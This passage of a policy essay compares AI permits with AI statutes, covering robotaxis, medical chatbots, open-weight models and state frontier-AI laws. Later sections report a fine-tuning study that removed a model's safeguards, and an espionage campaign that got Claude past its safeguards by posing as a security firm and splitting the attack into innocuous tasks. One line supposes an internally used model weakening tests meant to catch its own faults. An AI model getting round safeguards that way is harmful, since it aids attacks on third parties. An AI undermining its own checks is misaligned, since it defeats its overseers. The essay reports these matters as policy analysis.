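Tesla's two stages in Nevada add up to 76 days. The best comparison is with the first letters in California, and Nevada was about three times as fast, mostly because it requires less proof. The total may be slightly higher than 76 days, because The Next Web gives June 5 as the filing date but the docket number begins with "26-05", which suggests that Tesla filed in May.

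The suspension and the freeway restriction differ from the other cases because the count of days starts with an event on the road. The result still depends on which event is chosen. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after its cars entered a closed section of Route 101, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as saying that "similar incidents" had occurred on May 18. Counting from that date gives 177 days.

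Eight of the eleven entries in the table let a company do more, and two restricted what a company could do. Quick approvals are good for companies and their customers, but they don't show that a licensing body can protect the public quickly. The evidence that it can comes from the two DMV orders, and in both cases the department already had the legal power to act and the hazard was obvious.

### How long AI statutes take

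Four state AI bills give a sense of how long the alternative takes.

| Bill | Introduced | Governor's decision | In effect | Introduction to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Feb. 7, 2024 | Vetoed Sept. 29, 2024 | Never | None (235 days to the veto) |
| California SB 53 | Jan. 7, 2025 | Signed Sept. 29, 2025 | Jan. 1, 2026 | 359 days |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Jan. 1, 2027 | About 22 months |
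| Colorado SB 24-205 | April 10, 2024 | Signed May 17, 2024 | First Feb. 1, 2026, then postponed to June 30, 2026 | At least 811 days |

The first three bills deal with developers of the most advanced models. Colorado's covers AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending.

A veto can set a legislature back most of a year. SB 53 was a narrower successor to SB 1047, so a fair count of the time California took might start with the earlier bill, for a total of 694 days. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that SB 1047 didn't consider whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. Permit conditions would meet that objection because they apply to a particular use.

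Colorado's law went from introduction to signature in 37 days, less time than staff needed for any of Waymo's advice letters. But legislators gave companies more than 20 months to prepare, then used a special session in August 2025 to postpone the law by another five months. It is unclear whether the law took effect in June 2026 as planned.

Writing general rules under an existing permit system takes about as long as passing a statute. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reports that the DMV released its draft rules on driverless vehicles in April 2025 and closed a second comment period that December. The final rules came out in April 2026, about a year after the draft, and SB 53 took about as long. The utilities commission took 372 days just to produce a draft, and KQED reported on October 30 that it was still adopting the rules. Rulemaking is the closest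 comparison with a statute because both change the terms for a whole industry.

A comparison of speed should also include the time it took to create the permit system. California's legislature passed its law on driverless cars in 2012. The DMV's first rules for cars with nobody inside came in 2018, and the utilities commission didn't approve paid driverless rides until June 2022. Regulators weren't responsible for all of that delay, since much of the decade went to making the technology work. Still, Waymo could get an answer in 42 days in 2024 only because the legislature and two agencies had already spent years developing the rules that staff applied.

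Implementing a statute can be very slow. Colorado's test for life insurers' algorithms was still unfinished five years after the statute passed. By contrast, Maryland could reject Allstate's pricing algorithm under a rating law that already covered it. Permit systems are much faster than legislatures when the law already forbids the conduct and the licensing body only has to apply it.

A faster permit decision also covers less than a statute. SB 53 took nearly a year but applied to every company within its terms on the same day. Waymo's fourth letter took more than half that time and covered only Waymo's expansion.

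### Did company reports change the terms?

If permit conditions are better informed than statutes, we would expect companies to report problems and regulators to then adjust their permits. Some cases fit this pattern. Maryland's insurance department demanded the price Allstate proposed for every customer and refused the plan after seeing those prices. Utah seems to have used its experience with Doctronic to write stricter terms for Nolla's acne service.

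Experience can also lead regulators to loosen permit conditions. Commissioner Matthew Baker's draft for the California Public Utilities Commission would simplify routine exemptions from the rules for ordinary passenger vehicles, partly because no safety problems have appeared.

But when regulators tightened terms for safety reasons, the information often came from somewhere else. The DMV learned from another government agency that a Cruise car had dragged a woman. San Francisco's dispatchers recorded how stalled Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance during the 2025 power outage. Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list after most of the state's medical board had called for suspending the pilot. It is unclear how the DMV first heard about Waymo's freeway incidents in November, but the Associated Press reported that a video of one circulated widely on social media.

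These cases may understate the value of routine reports, because outsiders notice dramatic failures more than quiet fixes. If a DMV engineer sees a problem in a company's monthly data and gets it fixed with a phone call, nobody writes a news story. But a licensing body could easily show that it learns from its data by publishing a list of the changes it made and the reports that prompted them.

Some permit data have had no visible effect on the permits. *Regulating Robotaxis* cites an analysis of the utilities commission's data showing that Waymo's cars in San Francisco drive without passengers more than 40 percent of the time. This figure is useful to anyone worried about congestion, but the commission's conditions for Waymo deal mostly with the safety of people inside the car, so staff had no obvious way to use it when they reviewed Waymo's expansions.

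A regulator can take years to learn even when it plans to. The utilities commission opened a rulemaking on the companies' data in August 2025, almost five years after promising one. The reasons in Baker's draft come largely from staff experience and from written comments by companies, cities and unions.

Data on the worst harms accumulate slowly. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, American vehicles have about 1.33 fatal collisions per 100 million miles, and Waymo had driven about 200 million miles by February 2026. At the ordinary rate, that distance would produce between two and three fatal collisions. Even if Waymo had had none, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per 100 million miles, slightly above the national average. A staged permit limits how many people face the risk in the meantime, but it can't produce this kind of evidence much faster without putting more cars on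 the road.

Less serious crashes are common enough to study. An independent study cited in *Regulating Robotaxis* found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and 15.5 for Uber. The study probably undercounts Uber's crashes, because the law requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, while many ordinary crashes go unreported. Mandatory reports are useful even when the licensing body does nothing with them, because outsiders can use them to check a company's claims.

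### Staff, skills and company records

Reports are useful only if someone has the time and skill to read them. Under the California Public Utilities Commission's current rules, staff must reconsider routine pilot-program exemptions, such as those for cars without rearview mirrors, every year, although the companies' underlying permits last three years. The commission describes "extensive correspondence" with companies over these filings. Baker's draft would reduce that work and leave staff more time to study crashes, which is a good reason to adopt this part of it even if the exemptions themselves are harmless.

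Nevada's commissioners approved three companies' plans for up to 7,000 robotaxis in a four-hour general session on August 20, according to *Tesla gets Nevada approval for up to 5,000 Robotaxis* (Alvarez, 2026). Staff had presumably done most of the work beforehand. But because Nevada relies on self-certification, neither the authority nor the state's DMV seems to have examined the software in any depth.

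Legislators usually know less about a product than the staff of a licensing body, though they can get help. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced models. SB 53's sponsor used the recommendations in their June 2025 report when he revised the bill. The veto delayed California's law but gave the legislature better information, much as a trial period can for a permitting agency.

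Both kinds of regulator depend on what companies record. A driverless car produces far more data than anyone would want to store, and the company generally decides what to keep. *Regulating Robotaxis* warns that, without a legal duty, companies may make "pragmatic or strategic decisions" about what to keep. California's 2012 law requires a car to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but in Cruise's case the most important footage showed what the car did afterward.

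A regulator can also collect careful records of the wrong activity. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in a year, and records when safety drivers took over. Waymo alone had driven 61.5 million miles over a longer period starting in 2023, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The annual report covers only testing, so it misses most of the driving that affects the public. The DMV's 2026 rules require broader reporting, which should help.

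One advantage of a licensing body is that it can refuse to decide until a company answers its questions, as commission staff did with Waymo in May 2026. A legislative committee can invite a company to testify or subpoena it, but the company can usually keep selling its product while the committee waits.

### Less public scrutiny

Critics can fairly object that officials and companies often settle permit conditions with few other people watching. Utah's medical board learned about the Doctronic agreement after the service had opened. Tesla asked Nevada to keep some of its application confidential, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's notice. Clark County, where Tesla's cars will operate, told Fortune (2026) that it doesn't authorize robotaxis but is "directly impacted" by them.

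A bill normally goes through public hearings and recorded votes, and voters can remove the legislators who supported it. But legislatures also make private deals, as when New York's governor and legislative leaders negotiated major changes to the RAISE Act after both houses had passed it. California's advice letter process is fairly open by comparison, since the utilities commission posts the protests, the replies and the staff's reasons, though the public has little power to change the result.

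Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a remedy they called tripartism, in which a public interest group joins the negotiations between the regulator and the company. The group would see all the information the regulator has and have the same right as the regulator to sue the company. A patients' group could have played this role in Utah before Doctronic's launch. Including a group would take time, and companies would worry about trade secrets, but the Utah dispute suggests that leaving people out can also cause delay later. The group would also have to represent the public, and people could fight over which group to choose.

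### A cap that rose 500-fold

Nevada raised its limit on Tesla's fleet from 10 cars to 5,000 in 24 days, before the small fleet could have produced much evidence. Flexible permit conditions are supposed to let a regulator respond to evidence, but they also let a regulator relax a limit without it. A limit written into a statute would have lasted at least until the legislature met again.

The new figure is less dramatic than it looks, since Tesla hopes to have only about half that many cars within a year. The Nevada Transportation Authority still controls the permit and can act if the cars perform badly. According to the state official who oversees the agency, it has also committed to reviewing its rules and adjusting them when appropriate. Even so, Collingridge's dilemma applies again, because a later restriction would be harder to impose on 2,500 cars with regular customers than on ten.

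One solution is to make permits easier to tighten than to loosen. A regulator could keep its emergency powers but promise not to raise a cap until the company has driven a stated number of miles and the public has seen the results. California's minimum test mileage requirement already works somewhat like this before deployment. This approach would delay safe services for people who would benefit from them, so the regulator should require only the evidence it will use.

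### Protection for existing businesses

Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the interests of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account by the economist George Stigler, argues that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors away. Physicians on a medical board could block prescribing software for that reason, and taxi companies could ask for a tight limit on robotaxis.

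Economists have tested part of this argument on occupational licenses, which control who may practice a trade. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that American workers with a required license earned about 18 percent more than comparable workers without one. Some of the difference may come from skills that their survey couldn't measure, but customers probably pay for part of it.

It is less clear whether customers get better service for the money. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied an online market for home repairs and improvements. Where state licensing was stricter, prices were higher and there was less competition, but customers were no more satisfied. Customer ratings are a weak test of safety, though, since a homeowner may not notice bad wiring for years.

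A 2016 study by Kleiner and three colleagues is closer to the dispute over prescribing software because it examined how much states let nurse practitioners do without a physician's supervision. Where the rules were stricter, a routine checkup for a child cost 3 to 16 percent more, and the researchers found no difference in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. This supports Utah's decision to question whether a physician must approve every refill. It doesn't show that the software is safe, because the study was about nurse practitioners, who have years of clinical training.

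Licensing can also save lives. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that American laws from 1900 to 1940 requiring midwives to have a license reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. Midwives' skills varied widely at the time, and a pregnant woman had little way to judge them. People who use medical AI or ride in a driverless car have a similar problem, so the evidence on midwives may be a better guide than the evidence on home repairs. But all these studies measure the effect of deciding who may enter a trade, not of adjusting one company's permit terms as evidence comes in.

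So far, the older industries have mostly lost to AI companies. Nevada rejected the taxi companies' request for a hearing, and Utah kept the Doctronic pilot running over the medical board's objections. The bigger danger may be that AI companies capture regulators. Nevada gave all three robotaxi applicants the fleet ceilings they had asked for, though the applicants may simply have met the legal requirements. Moving the decision to a legislature wouldn't remove AI companies' influence, because they also lobby legislatures, as several did against SB 1047.

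Permits could also protect the first successful AI company from later ones. *Regulating Robotaxis* predicts that the market will become concentrated because a large fleet has lower costs and can reach the next rider sooner. In late 2025, Waymo already had 22 percent of app-based rides within San Francisco. The permit process adds to a newcomer's expenses, but probably little compared with the billions of dollars each major company has spent on its driving system.

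The article recommends letting any qualified company enter the market, banning contracts that lock in customers or partners, and letting riders reach competing fleets through one service. It argues that competition could also improve safety, because independently developed driving systems might eventually serve as backups for each other.

A fixed citywide cap on robotaxis would work against this. New York's cap on taxis pushed the price of a medallion, the permit attached to each cab, above $1 million at its peak, which gave owners a strong reason to oppose new medallions. Nevada instead sets a cap for each company, so a newcomer can apply without waiting for Tesla or Waymo to give up cars.

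## Which AI systems do existing permits fail to reach?

A licensing body can set terms only when somebody needs its permission. Some AI systems fall outside those terms because the law classifies them differently from systems that do similar work. Others do things that require no permission anywhere.

### Tesla's paid rides in California

Since July 2025, Tesla has carried paying passengers in California without either of the permits that Waymo needs. Its cars can do much of their own driving, but a Tesla driver sits behind the wheel. In comments filed with the utilities commission, Tesla (2025) said it had given more than 40,000 rides by the end of October 2025 and had used its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software for at least part of nearly all of them.

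California counts a car as autonomous from Level 3 upward on a scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering society. Tesla classifies its system as Level 2, which means the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car can drive without anyone ready to take over, as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain.

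The classification largely determines which permits apply. According to CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, a Level 2 car doesn't need a DMV permit for autonomous vehicles and can't get one. The commission's own permits for autonomous service depend on the DMV's, so the car falls outside both programs. Pat Tsen, a senior commission official, said in March that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" (Electrek, 2026). Tesla has a charter permit, the kind a limousine company holds. That permit alone wouldn't allow autonomous rides, even with someone behind the wheel (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

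The Autonomy Economy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) points out that a charter permit doesn't require the safety reports and quarterly filings that Waymo must submit. The permit also lets Tesla charge fares. A company whose service could look nearly identical to a passenger can't collect fares in the commission's pilot program if it declares its cars autonomous, even with a safety driver in every car.

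The DMV also learns very little from Tesla's rides. Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) found that the company had logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. It would need 50,000 to apply for a driverless testing permit. Sources disagree about which DMV permit, if any, Tesla now holds. The Autonomy Economy reported in August that it had no testing permit, while CBT News says state records put it at the earliest stage, testing with a driver. Either way, Tesla can't lawfully operate its cars without a driver, and that still seemed to be the case in early December.

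#### Should the driver make such a difference?

Tesla argues that it would be odd to restrict driver-assistance software in taxis when anyone in California may use the same software in a private car without a permit. The driver remains responsible, and the software warns them if they seem inattentive. If they still don't pay attention, it switches off for the rest of the drive. Tesla supports training for drivers, but wants each company to decide what the training contains.

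Tesla also cites its record. It had reported three incidents involving its California passenger cars to federal regulators, and it says its software caused none of them. In one, a customer opened a door into the path of a cyclist, and in the other two, someone hit the Tesla from behind. But if the 40,000 rides averaged five miles, the cars had covered only 200,000 miles. Tesla puts the national average at one crash per 702,000 miles. At that rate, ordinary drivers would have had about 0.3 crashes over the same distance, so a good record at this stage is weak evidence that the cars are safe.

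The weakness in Tesla's argument is that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Better software can make this problem worse, because the driver has less to do. Yet a better system doesn't automatically move up the SAE scale, because the levels depend on how the manufacturer designed the feature to be used. Tesla's system can stay at Level 2 as long as the company designs it for a driver who must watch the road.

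When the California Public Utilities Commission opened its current rulemaking, it asked whether charter companies using Level 2 systems should train their drivers, inform passengers, get their consent or carry more insurance. Tesla supports telling customers in advance but opposes requirements to carry extra insurance or to ask passengers again before the driver switches the system on. The commission's September draft addresses none of these questions. The commission could start by requiring mileage and crash reports from any carrier that routinely uses driver assistance on paid trips. It could then compare Tesla's service with the others without deciding whether the car is autonomous.

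### Tesla's Cybercabs in New York

New York City makes the same distinction. In late summer 2026, people began to notice Tesla's Cybercab taxis around the city. The driverless version that Tesla runs elsewhere has no steering wheel, but these had one, with a person behind it, according to Khalifeh (2026) in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*.

New York City's transportation department said that Tesla was testing a Level 2 system and didn't need a permit. Officials hadn't known Tesla's cars were coming and contacted the company after seeing them on the road, according to Khalifeh (2026) in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*. Waymo, which classifies its system as Level 4, needed city and state approval to test with a person behind the wheel. It submitted 10 reports and met with the department more than 20 times.

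As of mid-September, Tesla wasn't offering rides to the public in New York, though it was hiring "AI safety operators" in Queens and Buffalo. It is unclear whether Tesla has since applied for a permit. Bruce Schaller, a transportation analyst who studied Uber's growth in the city, speculated that Tesla may want to build a group of supporters before regulators act, as Uber did.

New York should not require a permit for every car with driver assistance, since many ordinary cars now have it. But a company that runs a fleet to develop a driverless taxi is doing something different from a commuter who uses the same feature on a highway. A licensing law could be based on the purpose of the driving as well as the level of the software. The company would then have to notify the city before testing, even if it didn't need approval.

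### Chatbots that give professional advice

Tesla's drivers work under a permit with few terms about AI. A chatbot that gives medical or legal advice usually has no permit. Its advice can still be illegal, because licensing laws also forbid practicing without a license. But a medical board has much less power over an unlicensed company. It has no license to suspend, so it or another state agency has to prove in court that the company was practicing medicine.

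In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose site, Character.AI, lets users create and talk to fictional characters. The state asked the court to stop the company from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine. According to the complaint, an investigator told Emilie, a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, about feeling sad and empty. Emilie brought up depression, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

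Other officials have relied on laws against deception. In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio for presenting chatbots as mental health tools. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." The commission said DoNotPay had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

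A deception case is easier to win because the state only has to show that the company misled people. Nobody has to decide where general information ends and medical practice begins. But a company can comply by changing how it describes the product, as Tesla did in California.

#### Why disclaimers matter so much

Character.AI tells users that its characters aren't real people and that what they say should be treated as fiction, so the company can argue that no reasonable user would mistake Emilie for a doctor. Pennsylvania can answer that a general warning does little good when the character insists that it has a license. Pennsylvania's argument seems stronger, especially when a user is lonely or in distress, but a court would have to consider what users saw and understood.

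In Texas, a disclaimer can exempt legal software from the rules against practicing law without a license. In 1999, a federal judge there held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts, amounted to the unlicensed practice of law. The Texas legislature quickly exempted software with a clear and conspicuous statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then threw out the ruling. The exemption made sense for a program that filled in standard forms, but a modern chatbot can ask about a user's divorce, apply the law to the answers and draft a letter to the other side, which is much closer to a lawyer's work.

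#### Why general-purpose design makes it harder

Professional licensing can miss a general chatbot such as ChatGPT because, unlike Emilie, it isn't presented as a member of a profession. It may help a student with algebra, then tell the student's mother whether two of her medicines interact, though its developer never opened a medical practice or advertised a doctor. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. ChatGPT's answers don't go through the physician review that Utah requires of Doctronic.

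Traditional law gives two analogies for chatbots, and neither fits well. A person can write a medical textbook explaining the symptoms of depression without a license, but a physician needs one to examine a patient and recommend treatment. A chatbot starts with the same information as the textbook, but tailors it to the person and asks follow-up questions. If a board treated every such conversation as medical practice, the developer might have to block much harmless, useful help, but if it treated none of them that way, a company could offer something close to medical care without meeting any medical standard.

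It can also be unclear who is responsible under a licensing law written for a person who displays a false diploma. On Character.AI, for example, users write many of the characters, while the company supplies the model that produces the words.

States have begun to write narrower rules. Since January 2026, California has barred AI companies from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the care, and its licensing boards can enforce the ban. Illinois went further in August 2025 and barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. After *Chiles*, a company might challenge the Illinois law as a limit on speech. California's law is safer from that challenge, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot that gives bad medical advice without claiming to be licensed.

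### Systems that need no local permission

A permit usually depends on a place, a profession or a sale. Some uses of AI involve none that a licensing body can act on.

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A person with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. The developer can't see how that person uses it, correct a fault in that copy or cut off access. The user can also train it further. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that this can remove safeguards. They got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by training it on 10 examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI ran that model on its own servers and could at least screen the training data. No one else can screen the data when a user trains a model on their own computer.

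The rules of a licensed field still apply when someone in it downloads a model. A hospital that runs one on its own servers still has licensed physicians, and an insurer still has to justify its prices. Existing permits don't reach a downloaded model when the user isn't doing anything that requires a license.

With a remote service, the developer keeps the model and people use it over the internet. Like a licensing body, the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it follows its own rules. The user's city hasn't issued a permit for the service, and the data center's permits don't cover it. A state can regulate a distant company that serves its residents, as privacy laws do, but its legislature normally has to pass a statute first.

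Companies also use their most capable models internally before releasing them. A developer might let a model write code or run experiments. No patient or passenger is involved, and the company isn't selling the model yet, so no licensing body has a reason to ask about this use. Internal use could still cause serious harm. The model might weaken the tests meant to detect its own faults, or an intruder might steal the weights.

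### A cyberattack, step by step

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Anthropic's Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only a few important points.

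Anthropic didn't need a license to train Claude, the model used in the attack. Permits for the data centers where Claude ran wouldn't normally address its ability to hack. The attackers got access to the model from Anthropic rather than from a public body. They got around the safeguards by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm and dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

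Some of the victims were the first businesses in this chain to hold licenses. New York's Department of Financial Services, for example, requires the banks and insurers it licenses to maintain cybersecurity programs. Such requirements can make a bank harder to break into, which is probably the most useful thing permits can do about cyberattacks. But they protect only the businesses the regulator covers, and attackers can look for an easier target.

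A licensing requirement would not stop hackers, because permits work on companies that want to keep operating in the open. The hackers Anthropic caught were already breaking criminal law and hiding their identities. Anthropic stopped them by banning the accounts it found, but it would have had no accounts to ban if they had used a downloaded model.

The remaining opportunities to intervene come when the developer decides how to test the model, whether to release it, who may use it and whether to publish its weights. No city or professional board controls those decisions.

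### What the new state laws add

California's SB 53 applies directly to AI developers, whether or not anyone uses their models in a licensed field. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York and Illinois laws take a similar approach, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the payments news site The Paypers.

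| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration is open | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
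| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Proposed; not law | Get government approval before releasing an advanced model |

A safety framework is the company's written account of how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

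SB 53 also requires large developers to address internal use of their models in their frameworks and to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. None of the permits discussed so far has a similar requirement.

SB 53 leaves most of the standards to the developer. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, but a vague framework is hard to violate. The DMV can refuse to let a car on the road, but SB 53 doesn't let the state block a model's release over a weak framework. New York officials will learn who the large developers are through registration, but the state doesn't approve each model before release.

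Illinois's audits should help with part of this problem. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An outside auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. But if the auditor checks only compliance with the company's own framework, the audit won't show whether those were the right tests.

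Incident reports also have limits. The 2025 espionage campaign happened before SB 53 took effect, and the company probably wouldn't have had to report it under that law anyway, because the attack caused no known deaths or billion-dollar losses and people still directed it. A state that wanted early warning of smaller attacks would need a lower reporting threshold.

SB 53 also overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A California county that added model safety tests to a data center permit would face this obstacle along with the others.

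### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require something like a permit for the model itself. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and developers would need its approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. Two other congressional proposals would also let the government block dangerous models. None of the three was law as of December 4.

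Requiring approval differs most clearly from the state laws when a model is downloadable. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its framework and test results, release the weights and then report an incident. By then, people may have made thousands of copies. If release required approval, officials could examine the model while they could still keep it from spreading. Approval is less urgent for a remote service because the developer can withdraw it or add safeguards later.

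A regulator can name the roads, speeds and weather in which it expects a robotaxi to work, but nobody can list all the uses of a general model. A regulator that had to approve general models would therefore have to choose a few serious dangers and decide how much evidence is enough. If it demanded too much, it would hold back useful models and favor companies that could afford a long review. Approval that covered only public release would also come too late to prevent accidents during internal use. An American rule couldn't easily stop someone from downloading a model that a foreign developer had published abroad.

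Still, a national regulator could examine a model once, so that hundreds of cities and boards don't have to repeat work they can't sensibly repeat. The local bodies would have to judge the particular use. If the regulator approved a model's resistance to helping with biological weapons, a medical board still wouldn't know whether the model could safely renew a prescription for a blood thinner.

### Can hospitals and insurers make suppliers change?

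Existing permits may reach further than this account suggests, because developers want licensed customers. A hospital can refuse to buy a model until the supplier provides test results, and an insurer that has to answer to examiners can insist on a right to audit. If enough customers ask for the same thing, the supplier may improve the product for everyone.

Something like this happened with software for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, whose records systems many American hospitals use, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the warnings with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent. Yet it issued alerts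 for 18 percent of all hospital stays, so staff had many warnings to check and still couldn't rely on them.

Epic defended the model at first. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled it, changing its definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The hospitals were in a strong position because they had the records needed to test Epic's claims, failures were fairly easy to count, and they could turn the feature off. Hospitals that had never studied the original model could also benefit from the revision.

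Medical licensing is harder to credit with the change. The evidence came from published research, and no medical board seems to have ordered Epic to do anything. Licensing may have contributed by making physicians and hospitals answerable for poor care. But many hospitals had used the model for years without publishing a test of it, so this responsibility alone hadn't been enough.

Suppliers of general models can also meet licensed customers' needs without changing the product for anyone else. For certain business services, OpenAI will sign the privacy contracts that federal health law requires, but those contracts don't protect patients who type their symptoms into ordinary consumer accounts. An insurer could obtain an audit of the model it uses for claims without learning anything about the developer's unreleased models.

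The buyers' interests set another limit. A hospital has good reason to care whether a model misses sepsis or invents a drug dose, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model helps strangers break into a power company. It could ask for those tests, and a large group of hospitals and insurers might get them, especially if their regulators all recommended the same contract terms. There seem to be no documented cases of licensed customers making a developer delay a frontier model's general release over such a danger. Even if they did, their contracts wouldn't bind another developer that had already published a similar model for anyone to download.
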